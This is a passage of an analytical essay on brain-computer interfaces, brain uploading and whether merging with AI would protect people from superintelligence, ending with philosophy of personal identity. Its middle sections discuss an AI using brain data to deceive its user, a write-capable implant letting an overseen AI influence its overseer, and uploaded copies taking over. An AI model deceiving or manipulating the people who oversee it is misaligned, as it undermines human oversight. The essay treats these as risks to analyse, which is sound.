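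Arbaugh's recovery is good news for patients, because a damaged implant can still be useful. But it also means that steering a cursor takes very little access to the brain, so a company could keep improving its cursor scores for years without coming much closer to recording memories or abstract thoughts.

Other electrodes have lasted longer than Arbaugh's. Most academic trials have used the Utah array, a small square of stiff needles. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) covers 14 people with these arrays. Most of the arrays continued to pick up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years, but a merger would have to last for decades. Xing and colleagues conclude that no type of implanted BCI can yet be called generally safe. Patient groups are small and sometimes overlap between studies, and long-term follow-up is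 incomplete.

### Writing to the brain

Kurzweil's phone in the brain would have to send answers into the user's head. Today's implants can't deliver an answer or any other thought. They pass a small current through an electrode, which excites perhaps hundreds or thousands of nearby neurons at once, and those neurons may have quite different functions. Stimulating the touch area of the brain produces a tingle or a feeling of pressure that seems to come from a finger, and stimulating the visual area produces a spot of light.

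Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Over six months, she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of simple objects from the patterns of light the electrodes produced. Neuralink plans a vision implant with a stimulation chip that has 1,680 channels, according to Neurotech Reports. If every channel produced a separate dot, which is optimistic, the user would see a picture about 41 dots wide and 41 high. According to Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*, the human study is upcoming and the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat called Kaya.

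Putting a sentence into someone's brain would be much harder than putting a picture there. The visual cortex is laid out roughly like a map of what the eyes see, so engineers know where to stimulate to make a dot appear on the left. Researchers have no comparable map of where a given person's brain holds the meaning of "mortgage", and the meaning is probably spread across neurons in many areas. The memory experiments described earlier avoided this problem because they strengthened a process already under way in the patient's hippocampus and did not insert a new memory.

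Until someone can write this kind of content into the brain, the closest link an implant can provide between its user and a chatbot is a read-only one, like the device Altman said he might want. That is far from a merger that combines a person's thoughts with an AI's.

### One electrode for 84 million neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons. A poll that sampled the world's eight billion people at the same rate would include about 95 of them.

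The ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat. One electrode can pick up several neurons, and neighbouring neurons often carry overlapping information, so engineers don't need to record every neuron. A few hundred electrodes are enough to work out where a person is trying to move their hand. But all 1,024 electrodes sit in a patch of cortex a few millimetres across, while the activity behind a decision or a memory is spread over much of the brain, so adding electrodes to the same patch would not reach it.

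The BRAIN Initiative, a US government research programme, once aimed to record a million neurons at the same time, which would still be only one in 86,000 of the brain's neurons. Benjamin Rapoport of Precision Neuroscience, which makes a thin film of up to 1,024 electrodes that lies on the brain's surface, thinks the target was misconceived. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that he considers a whole-brain interface "more fundamentally, a data milestone" than a hardware one. Precision has combined recordings from 70 patients, covering more than 100,000 electrode placements in total, into a single reference atlas.

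Such an atlas could make decoders quicker to set up, because the software would start with some information about what each region does. It doesn't connect anyone's whole brain to a computer, since each patient contributed recordings from only part of the brain. It is also of limited use for a merger meant to preserve one particular person, because it describes what many brains have in common.

### Ultrasound, magnetic fields and nanoparticles

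Few healthy people will agree to brain surgery just to control a computer more easily, so several companies are looking for ways to reach more of the brain with less surgery. Ultrasound has attracted the most attention, and Merge Labs has chosen it. It detects brain activity indirectly, through blood flow, which increases in a region when the neurons there become more active. A probe sends sound waves into the head and picks up the echoes from blood cells, which software uses to map blood flow and volume.

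In June 2026 the startup Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image ever taken of blood vessels in a living human brain through an intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains the method. Technicians feed tiny gas bubbles into the subject's bloodstream for four minutes. The bubbles reflect sound much more strongly than blood cells do, and they are sparse enough for software to locate the centre of each one very precisely. Millions of these positions together trace the vessels.

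The June image shows where the blood vessels run, but not brain activity. To follow activity, Aleph would have to measure moment-to-moment changes in blood flow, which it wants to do without bubbles. Without them, the signal is much weaker, and the technique that made the June image so sharp no longer works. Aleph hopes that machine learning on a large dataset will make up for some of the loss.

Even a perfect map of blood flow would be a blurred and delayed record of what neurons do. Aleph thinks ultrasound could eventually record a million points, each less than a millimetre across. The brain has 86 billion neurons, so each point would average the activity of about 86,000 of them. Blood flow also takes a second or more to respond to a spike that lasts a thousandth of a second, so it is a poor signal for steering a cursor quickly.

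Blood flow does reveal something about thoughts. MindEye, the system that inspired Aleph, uses blood-flow measurements from an MRI scanner to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. In 2021 Sumner Norman, now at Merge Labs, and colleagues used ultrasound through an opening in the skull to predict whether a monkey was about to look or reach to the left or the right. In both cases researchers trained a decoder on an individual brain for a narrow task, but nobody has used blood flow to follow a train of thought.

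Bridge Neurotech, Biederman's new company, is recruiting for its first human study. Volunteers will do simple tasks while the company measures their brain activity with ultrasound, and it will use AI models to try to decode the results. The study is open to healthy adults and to people who have had a piece of skull replaced with certain artificial materials, some of which let ultrasound through more easily than bone does. Merge Labs plans to add proteins that brain cells would probably have to produce themselves. That would require some form of gene therapy, which can be a serious medical intervention even if the interface doesn't require drilling into the skull.

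Magnetic fields offer a faster signal. Meta's Brain2Qwerty, the subject of the company's *From Brain Waves to Words*, turns brain recordings into text without surgery. In the original 2025 study, volunteers with working hands typed sentences, and the system tried to recover the text from the magnetic fields that their brain activity produced. The scanner that measured these fields filled a specially shielded room.

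Subsense, a company Kurzweil advises, hopes to replace electrodes with nanoparticles taken through the nose. Some nanoparticles turn a magnetic field into a small electric one, so a coil outside the head can use them to stimulate nearby neurons. Kristen Kozielski and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had changed the behaviour of mice this way, but they injected the particles directly into the brain. Subsense must also show that enough particles reach the right places from the nose, that they can carry signals out of the brain as well as into it, and that they can stay there or leave without doing harm. The nanobots that Kurzweil expects to link the cortex to the cloud in the 2030s are further off, since no one has demonstrated one in any animal.

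### Wiring maps and simulated brains

Uploading needs much more information than a BCI does, although that information may not have to come from a living brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the task into three parts: recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a computer model that behaves the same way.

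Mapping has advanced the most. To make a connectome, or wiring map, researchers cut preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A map published in 1986 covered the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A 2025 map of a male fly also included the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord.

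In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contained about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the map can be compared with activity in the living brain. Another group had mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A human brain is more than a million times larger, so imaging all of it at the same resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes.

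In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues came closest to turning a brain map into a working brain when they built a simulation from the FlyWire map. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total reached a threshold. The number of connections between two neurons set the strength of the signal. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments on real flies.

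This is impressive for such a crude model, and it supports the uploaders' belief that wiring explains a great deal. But the simulation captured a few feeding and grooming circuits that most fruit flies share, and it could not learn. Someone paying for an upload would want their own habits and memories preserved, and nobody tested whether the simulation reproduced those of the particular fly whose brain had been sliced.

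The same problem affects the largest simulation of a mammal's cortex. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and partners in Japan announced a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, which ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about cell types and how those types tend to connect, so it does not represent any individual mouse's cortex.

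A wiring map also leaves out much of what makes a brain work. It shows that two neurons connect but gives only a rough idea of how strongly. It usually doesn't show which ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour) each cell has, or how connections change with experience. It misses the many chemical signals that drift between cells with no direct connection. In a 2023 paper, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring alone predicted, partly because of chemicals released outside the connections. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years but still have no simulation that does everything the worm does.

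Emulation may still be possible. Better microscopes could record some of the missing molecules, and a model trained on activity as well as wiring could infer others. Gradual replacement is harder, because an artificial neuron would have to do the original neuron's work inside a living brain, in real time, without disturbing the neurons around it. Nobody has replaced even one neuron in a human brain with a device that took over its work.

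### Nectome's preserved brains

Nectome proposes to preserve brains now and leave the scanning to a later generation. Technicians first pump a chemical called glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It binds proteins together and fixes the structure of the tissue within minutes. They then add a form of antifreeze and cool the brain to about -135°C, where it turns glassy without forming the ice crystals that would tear it apart. Glutaraldehyde kills any cell still alive, so the method offers no prospect of reviving the brain itself.

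The evidence comes mainly from animals. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that supports this research, awarded the technique a prize in 2016 for preserving a rabbit brain and another in 2018 for a pig brain. Its judges examined samples under an electron microscope and found the connections between neurons intact and traceable, so a preserved brain could plausibly be used to make a wiring map. Nobody has extracted a memory from one or shown that the method keeps every molecule that memories depend on.

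In 2018 the MIT Media Lab ended its link with the company, saying that neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any method of preservation keeps everything that matters to memory and the mind. Altman had paid a deposit to join the company's waiting list of about 25 people, and he told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

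## Would merging protect people from superintelligent AI?

Musk and Altman hope merging would stop a more capable intelligence from pushing humans aside. Two years before Musk co-founded Neuralink, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to make anyone superintelligent. If he is right, they are also unlikely to make anyone a match for a superintelligent machine.

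Bostrom first points out that implant surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability may accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. Bostrom doubts that implants can offer one, because a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex interprets.

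Sending more data into the brain would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that use the data, which make up most of the brain. A machine that could do the work of most of a brain would already be a human-level AI, and there would be no need to implant it. Bostrom also doubts that people could download knowledge from one another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book, each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format to copy.

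The comparison with the eye covers only input to the brain, while Musk complains mostly about slow output. Faster output would help only if people think faster than they can type.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered almost a century of measurements and concluded that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To find a person's rate, Zheng and Meister work out how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time, and ignore differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist produces two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the sum is:

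2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before making any moves. Memory champions take in about 5 bits per second from strings of binary digits and 18 from a deck of cards. Some everyday tasks give higher figures, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages, so 10 bits per second is a loose average. Even 50 would be a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses collect.

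Zheng and Meister call the feeling that thought runs far ahead of speech "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as though they could do them all at once. They predict that with an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record for moving a cursor is already close to that figure, at 11.32 bits per second. If scores rise far above it as companies add electrodes, that will be evidence against the prediction.

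Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a much higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter here because a merger is supposed to pass people's conscious wishes on to the machine.

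Musk's defenders can argue more strongly from the fact that nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister looked for a scarce resource in the brain to explain it and didn't find one. A simulated circuit that makes simple decisions needs only about 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit under a square millimetre of cortex. Perhaps a future device could get around a limit that doesn't come from a shortage of neurons. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist undetected.

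Jiang still expects successive improvements in implant hardware to bring smaller gains, because the user has to recognise and approve a decoded thought before it counts as something they have said. People prepare words they never say and begin actions they cancel. A computer that received all of this would learn more about its user without the user having told it anything.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts that human decisions are slow, although his company, Paradromics, makes high-bandwidth implants and he has a commercial reason to disagree with Zheng and Meister. He argues that high data rates are still useful because a decoder needs detailed recordings to extract even a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people want to see and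 move for themselves, and that someone who tells a robot to play golf misses the experience of playing. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that implants would help anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

### The slow part sets the pace

Suppose that a job takes ten hours and that one of those hours needs a human brain, for example to decide what the result should be. An AI does the rest and keeps getting faster. If *h* is the share of the original time that needs the brain, and the remainder runs *s* times faster, then:

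total speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Here *h* is 0.1, so the total speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast the AI becomes. The last column of the table shows how much faster the job would go if the AI also did the person's hour of work, at the same rate as everything else.

| Speed of the AI part (*s*) | Time for the whole job | Total speed-up | Brain's share of the time | Further speed-up from removing the person |
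|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 | 92% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 32 seconds | 9.9 | 99% | 101 |

The last column is worrying because the faster the AI is, the more speed an employer loses by keeping a person in the job. When the AI is ten times faster, the employer loses a little less than half the possible speed. When it is a thousand times faster, the job takes an hour with the person and 36 seconds without. Even employers with nothing against humans will have a reason to remove them, and the pressure will be strongest on a company or an army whose rivals have already done so.

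An implant would help somewhat. If the person spends half of the hour deciding and the other half typing and reading, an instant connection would remove the second half and raise the total speed-up at *s* = 1,000 from about 10 to about 20. The implant could not raise it further, because the person would still need half an hour to decide. Zheng and Meister's results suggest that the actual gain would be smaller, because people seem to talk and type at about the speed at which they think.

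A 2017 article in The Conversation, replying to Musk, predicted that people might be useful in brain-machine systems at first, but that there would be less and less reason to include them as the machines improved. Something similar has already happened in chess. For a while, a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and more powerful computers playing alone, but programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

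Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues for a similar limit on people's capacity for genuine consent. Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes a decision the person's own has to happen in the brain, and that the brain's processing capacity limits how much information it can exchange with a machine. The capacity for consent then has a fixed maximum, however powerful the attached machine is. If AI improves exponentially, it will eventually exceed that maximum. The model contains no measurements, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. But advocates of merging can't easily give up the first assumption, because humans are no longer in control if the machine makes the decisions. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue to address the limit, at a growing risk to the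 person's identity.

In June 2026 an OpenAI staff member who posts online as roon made the general point that the biological substrate can't keep up. This is right about any arrangement in which neurons do a fixed share of the work. One response is to shrink that share, *h*, so that people settle only the most important questions. Lowering *h* to 0.001 raises the ceiling from 10 to 1,000, but a person would then have 36 seconds to approve ten hours of work and would have to take nearly all of it on trust.

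### What the AI part wants

Trusting the AI would be reasonable if it shared the person's aims. Musk and Altman both assume that a merger would bring this about, but neither explains how. An AI could receive every thought its user has without caring what happens to that person. If the AI shares the person's aims before the surgery, its developers have already solved the control problem, but otherwise the merger connects an untrustworthy system to the person's brain.

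Some defenders reply that closer contact could help an AI work out what people want. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024 that argues for mostly non-surgical forms of merging, notes that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't write it down. The essay suggests that an AI with enough brain data might express its user's desires better than the user can. That would be valuable in an AI that is trying to help, but an AI trying to deceive its user could use the same understanding to do more harm.

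A merger also constrains only the AIs that take part in it. Even if a million people merged with friendly systems, another company could still build a superintelligence that included no humans and wasn't slowed down by human brains. Altman's single team of humans and AIs would then have a rival, which the merger was supposed to prevent.

The danger to the user depends heavily on whether the device can write to the brain. Nobody knows how to insert a belief, but influencing someone may take much less precision. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them press a lever to receive a small current. When the electrode was in certain areas, the rats pressed the lever again and again. The researchers didn't need to know how a rat's brain stores thoughts. A device could therefore become good enough to manipulate its owner well before it could deliver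 a useful answer from a chatbot to the brain.

People could also misuse such a link. An implant's designers and the surgeon who fits it choose where in the brain it reads and writes, and whoever controls its software can change what it does later. Musk wants implants to spread intelligence beyond governments and large corporations, but a company that could update everyone's implant overnight would have a kind of power that no government has had.

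Simpler implants are already vulnerable to intruders. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone with commercially available equipment could reprogram certain pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for a software update. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed. A pacemaker only regulates the heartbeat, and its owner can usually tell when something is wrong, but someone whose brain implant had altered their judgment would have to rely on that altered judgment to notice the change.

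AI also gives attackers a way to manipulate an implant without breaking into it. The article in The Conversation imagines an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and flags possible threats. Image-recognition systems can make wild mistakes when a picture is changed by less than 1%, so a criminal could fool the implant by changing their appearance. The guard could check a warning on a screen against the face in front of them, but a warning written directly into their visual experience would be much harder to check.

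Engineers could reduce these risks with a read-only device, a physical off switch, or software that only the user can change. A read-only device cannot stimulate the brain directly, which removes the worst possibilities. But the user would still depend on software to interpret noisy signals, and a decoder that selects the most likely words can select words the user would not have chosen. Jiang's requirement that users confirm each message would catch many of these errors, but it would sacrifice some of the speed the implant was meant to provide.

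### Which would come first?

Even a merger that worked would have to happen before AI became dangerous. Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will arrive sixteen years before the merger, so people would have to get through those years without the merger's protection.

Brain implants, like other medical devices, are improving more slowly than AI models. According to the investment firm Social Capital, Neuralink took five years to get from wired implants in rodents to a wireless one in a human. That is quick for a brain device, but almost three years after its first human operation, the company still has nothing on sale, and its speech implant is more accurate than the best one of 2023 but no faster. Over the same three years, AI models went from answering questions in a chat window to finishing a programmer's full day of work by themselves. A company can also give a new model to all of its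 users in an afternoon, while every implant requires an operation.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the engineer Trent McConaghy argues for accelerating BCIs as an answer to superintelligence, which he expected in perhaps three to ten years. More money would help, and AI might design better electrodes and decoders. But nobody can find out in two years whether an implant will be safe for ten. If an AI could do decades of neuroscience in a few months, people would have to trust it before they merged with anything. Governments or companies could also slow AI development until implants were ready, but then the slowdown would provide most of the protection.

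### Uploading as a safety route

Uploading answers the objection that human brains are too slow, because it replaces the brain with software. If the emulation runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, the person's one hour of work in a ten-hour job shrinks along with the other nine, and leaving the person out no longer saves time.

The classic argument that merging would protect people comes from Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. A faithful emulation of a human would have human values, whereas an AI designed from scratch could have almost any values. Emulations could then take their time and build more advanced AI carefully. Salamon imagines a race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as she says the United States once was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations think a thousand times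 faster than people, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design safety measures. The speedup applies only to thinking, since physical experiments would take as long as before, and the country would lose its lead if a rival stole the software. Even so, a small fraction of four thousand years would be more time than anyone now expects to have.

80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that researchers might understand an emulation better than other kinds of AI, because people have so much experience with human minds. They would also get some warning before a human was emulated, since somebody would presumably emulate a worm first. No complete worm emulation exists yet.

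Emulations with human values could still be dangerous. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that they could inherit aggression and a desire for power along with the ability to cooperate. At a workshop described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene raised the possibility that a single uploaded bad actor could become "a hegemonic god, of sorts". Copying increases the danger. A thousand copies of one person, each running a thousand times faster than a human, would do a million years of thinking every year. Salamon worries that a clan of identical copies could take over by out-competing everyone else or by hacking.

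Decent people might not stay decent as software either. They could edit themselves to become cleverer, and Salamon warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Other people could also alter them. An employer could save a worker at peak productivity and restart that version whenever the worker grew tired, and a dictator could restore an earlier version of anyone who began to have doubts. 80,000 Hours also questions whether human motives would last in such an alien environment, even if nobody tampered with them.

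Defenders can answer that the alternative may be a superintelligence with no human values, whereas even a selfish person usually cares whether other people are alive. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts this and treats a finished emulation as an AI that is at least mostly aligned with human interests. But it argues that long before researchers could emulate a whole person, they would discover how parts of the brain learn and reason, and AI companies could immediately use those discoveries to build more powerful systems that were not human. On this view, solving nearly all of emulation would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would make matters worse.

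The article also notes that researchers can't measure everything in a brain, so they may use machine learning to fill the gaps. It is easier to find an algorithm that works than to find the one the brain uses. The resulting emulation might behave just like a person for thirty seconds, then drift away from human behavior as its inhuman parts gained influence. This undermines the whole safety case, which depends on the emulation being a copy of someone.

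The risk of helping AI companies is smaller if they already have the dangerous algorithms, as the article allows, and it may also be smaller for research that only maps the brain's wiring. AI's rapid progress without brain scans makes it more plausible than it used to be that companies already have these algorithms, but it also leaves less time for emulation to come first. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a workshop judged emulation potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. If emulations did arrive first, somebody would probably still build a more capable kind of AI. As 80,000 Hours points out, humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

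### Overseeing AI without matching it

The most defensible version of the safety argument is that modest augmentation might help people supervise AI well, even if they can't keep pace with it. People often supervise work that they couldn't do themselves. A client can tell that a bridge is in the wrong place without being an engineer, and checking a finished sudoku is usually easier than solving one. *Humanity's Next Leap* compares the AI user of the near future to the chief executive of a vast organisation whose staff never sleep. Chief executives set goals, ask questions and step in when something looks wrong, without reading every email.

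A BCI could help a person oversee an AI. Brain recordings can contain signs that someone is tired, is paying attention or has noticed an error, sometimes before they report it. A system could use these signs to pause the AI when the overseer is surprised, or to call in a colleague when the overseer is tired. A faster connection would also leave the overseer more time to think. None of these uses requires an implant that can compete with a superintelligence, so the limit of 10 bits per second is a much smaller problem for this proposal than for Musk's.

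Bostrom's comparison with ordinary devices still applies, and so far ordinary devices perform better. *Humanity's Next Leap* mainly favors wearable technology, such as earbuds that might one day read the brain's electrical activity. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, people achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the BCI. An overseer who can't follow what an AI is doing probably needs clearer explanations and better tools for inspecting it, which can appear on a screen.

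Overseers also have to be free to disagree with the AI they oversee. A link that writes to the brain would let that AI influence its overseer, so a closer merger could make the overseer worse at the job. A read-only device avoids this problem, as long as the AI being overseen doesn't interpret the signals.

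## Would the merged being still be you?

Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI so that humans will still have a place in the world after superintelligence arrives. This assumes that the person who merges survives the process. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks this would be false for some mergers. A customer could die in the clinic and leave behind someone else, perhaps conscious, who remembers walking in and reports that everything went well.

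Her argument depends on the idea of an essential property, which is a characteristic that a thing must keep for as long as it exists. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) gives the example of a café's espresso machine. It is still the same machine after the barista switches it off, but it is gone if it melts. Applied to people, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person has essential properties, and stops existing on losing any one of them.
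2. Someone who knowingly gives up an essential property is therefore ending their own existence, even if they get superhuman intelligence in exchange.
3. Radical enhancement may remove an essential property.
4. Nobody knows for certain which properties are essential to a person.

Conclusion: anyone who undergoes radical enhancement may end their life without knowing it.

Turner and Schneider call the knowing trade in premise 2 "tantamount to suicide". But if premise 4 is true, real customers would not know what they were trading away, so their deaths would be closer to accidents. The argument also leaves open which enhancements are fatal. That depends on what a person is, which philosophers have debated since the seventeenth century.

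### Theories of personal identity

John Locke tied being the same person to memory. In 1785 Thomas Reid answered with a story about a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, then the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This breaks the basic rule of identity that if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

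Modern psychological continuity theories avoid the problem by using chains of psychological connections. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit counted the direct connections between a person on one day and on the next, such as memories, beliefs and intentions. He called the connection strong if there are at least half as many as hold from day to day in nearly every actual person's life. Someone today is continuous with an earlier person if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them, so the general can be the same person as the boy. Chains also allow enormous changes, provided they are slow. Schneider imagines someone who connects their retina to the internet in 2025, keeps buying upgrades, and is a superintelligence by 2600. On Parfit's test, that being could have forgotten the whole twenty-first century and still be continuous with the person who connected their retina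 in 2025.

Most advocates of uploading accept the version called patternism. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, where the molecules change constantly but the pattern stays. (He exaggerates when he writes that neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. The DNA in most neurons lasts for life, though much of the rest does turn over.) Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's *Artificial You*, describes the pattern as the person's whole computational configuration, including sensory systems, memories, attention and the circuits for general reasoning, which together make up the algorithm that the brain runs. Patternists therefore see no obstacle to changing the substrate.

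Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation. It has no location and nothing happens to it, whereas people move around, cause things and live through time. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that a person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. A patternist can reply that a person is a program while it is running, and a running program is a concrete process. But two computers running the same program are carrying out two processes, and it is hard to see why both should be one person.

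Brain-based materialists hold that a person is essentially their brain and body, and that thought can't move to another material. Soul theorists think the person is something non-physical. Defenders of the no-self view, who include the Buddha and, on a common reading, David Hume, think there are experiences but nobody who has them. They would reject premise 1 of Schneider's argument. The table shows what each theory implies about four kinds of merger, assuming that the artificial parts support consciousness. Whether they do is a separate dispute.

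| Theory | Implant that only adds | Gradual replacement of the whole brain | Scan-and-copy, brain destroyed | Scan-and-copy, brain left alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | You survive unless it drastically disrupts memory or character | You survive if memory and character carry over | You survive, unless the theory also requires the same brain | Original and copy both qualify, so the theory needs a further rule |
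| Patternism | You survive if your pattern does, but how much change is too much is unclear | You survive | You survive | Original and copy are both you, which leads to a contradiction |
| Brain-based materialism | You survive | You die at some point on the way | You die | You are the original, and the copy is someone else |
| Soul | You survive if your soul stays with your body | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul moves | At most one of them has your soul |
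| No self | No self to lose | No self to lose | No self to lose | No self to lose |

Professional philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34% favoured a psychological theory, 17% favoured a biological one, and 12% thought identity was a further fact beyond any facts about bodies and minds. Respondents also considered a teleporter that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, which 38% called survival and 31% called death. Supporters of psychological theories chose survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories chose death by 70% to 12%. In a 2020 follow-up that included a question about uploading, a little over half of respondents chose death and about a quarter chose survival.

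### The duplication problem

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005), Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to copy the configuration of his brain into an android. The android will take over his legal identity and possessions, while the biological Jake spends the rest of his life in a comfortable colony on the moon. Jake lies in the scanner looking forward to life as an android. When the doctor tells him he can come out, he finds he is still in his old body, with his old illness.

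Call Jake before the scan J, the man who climbs out of the scanner O, and the android A. A patternist has to reason as follows:

- O has J's pattern, so O = J.
- A has J's pattern, so A = J.
- Therefore O = A.

But O goes to the moon while A stays on Earth, and O can die while A lives on. One person cannot be both dead and alive. Schneider concludes that the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person, and that the android is "an unwitting impostor", as Nautilus quotes her.

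A patternist might reply that O and A begin to differ as soon as they wake up, so they no longer share a pattern. But everyone's pattern changes from one second to the next. If changes that small ended a person, nobody would survive for more than a moment. If they don't, O and A are both still close enough to J to count as Jake.

In the novel the original survives the scan, but most proposals for uploading, including the one Nectome has in mind, would destroy the brain. Schneider argues that the upload would not be you in either case. In an example she adapts from Parfit, NASA scans an astronaut's brain, destroys it and rebuilds it on a distant planet. If the equipment had failed to destroy the original brain, the astronaut would still be on Earth, so the person on the planet would be someone else. The person on the planet is exactly the same in both versions, so Schneider concludes that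 the astronaut dies whenever the equipment works. Chalmers sets out the same argument with BioDave, who keeps the brain, and DigiDave, who is the upload.

This reasoning works only if who someone is can't depend on what happens to somebody else. Most people find this obvious, but one of the main replies to Schneider denies it.

### A continuous path through space and time

If the pattern isn't enough, something else must pick out the real Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring continuity in space and time. People follow an unbroken path through the world, even when they fetch the mail. O follows such a path from the scanner to the spaceship to the moon. For the android to be Jake, Jake would have to live for 42 years in one body and then instantly appear in another place.

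Corabi and Schneider's *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012) argued against uploading along these lines, and they restate the argument in their chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito. In their example, a machine in Siena scans and destroys Fernando's brain while a computer in Washington reconstructs it. Information about his neurons crosses the Atlantic, but that information is not Fernando, just as a blueprint is not a house. For the upload to be him, Fernando himself would have to get from Siena to Washington without passing through anywhere in between, which ordinary large objects don't do.

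Chalmers replied with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. Some of its parts travelled there, but nobody would claim that Yale itself moved continuously along the road. Schneider and Corabi answer that a university is a conventional object, so people can decide what counts as the same one, whereas a human being is a natural object. This distinction is reasonable if there are deep facts about when a person continues to exist, but Parfit denied that there are any, so he would not have accepted it.

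The condition rules out less than Schneider claims when she writes in Nautilus that it would exclude "any kind of uploading". When Moravec's robot surgeon replaces a brain layer by layer, each artificial part takes over in the place where the old part was, so the patient never disappears from one location and reappears in another. The path has no gap and the pattern stays the same throughout, so the patient survives by Schneider's own amended test, which requires both.

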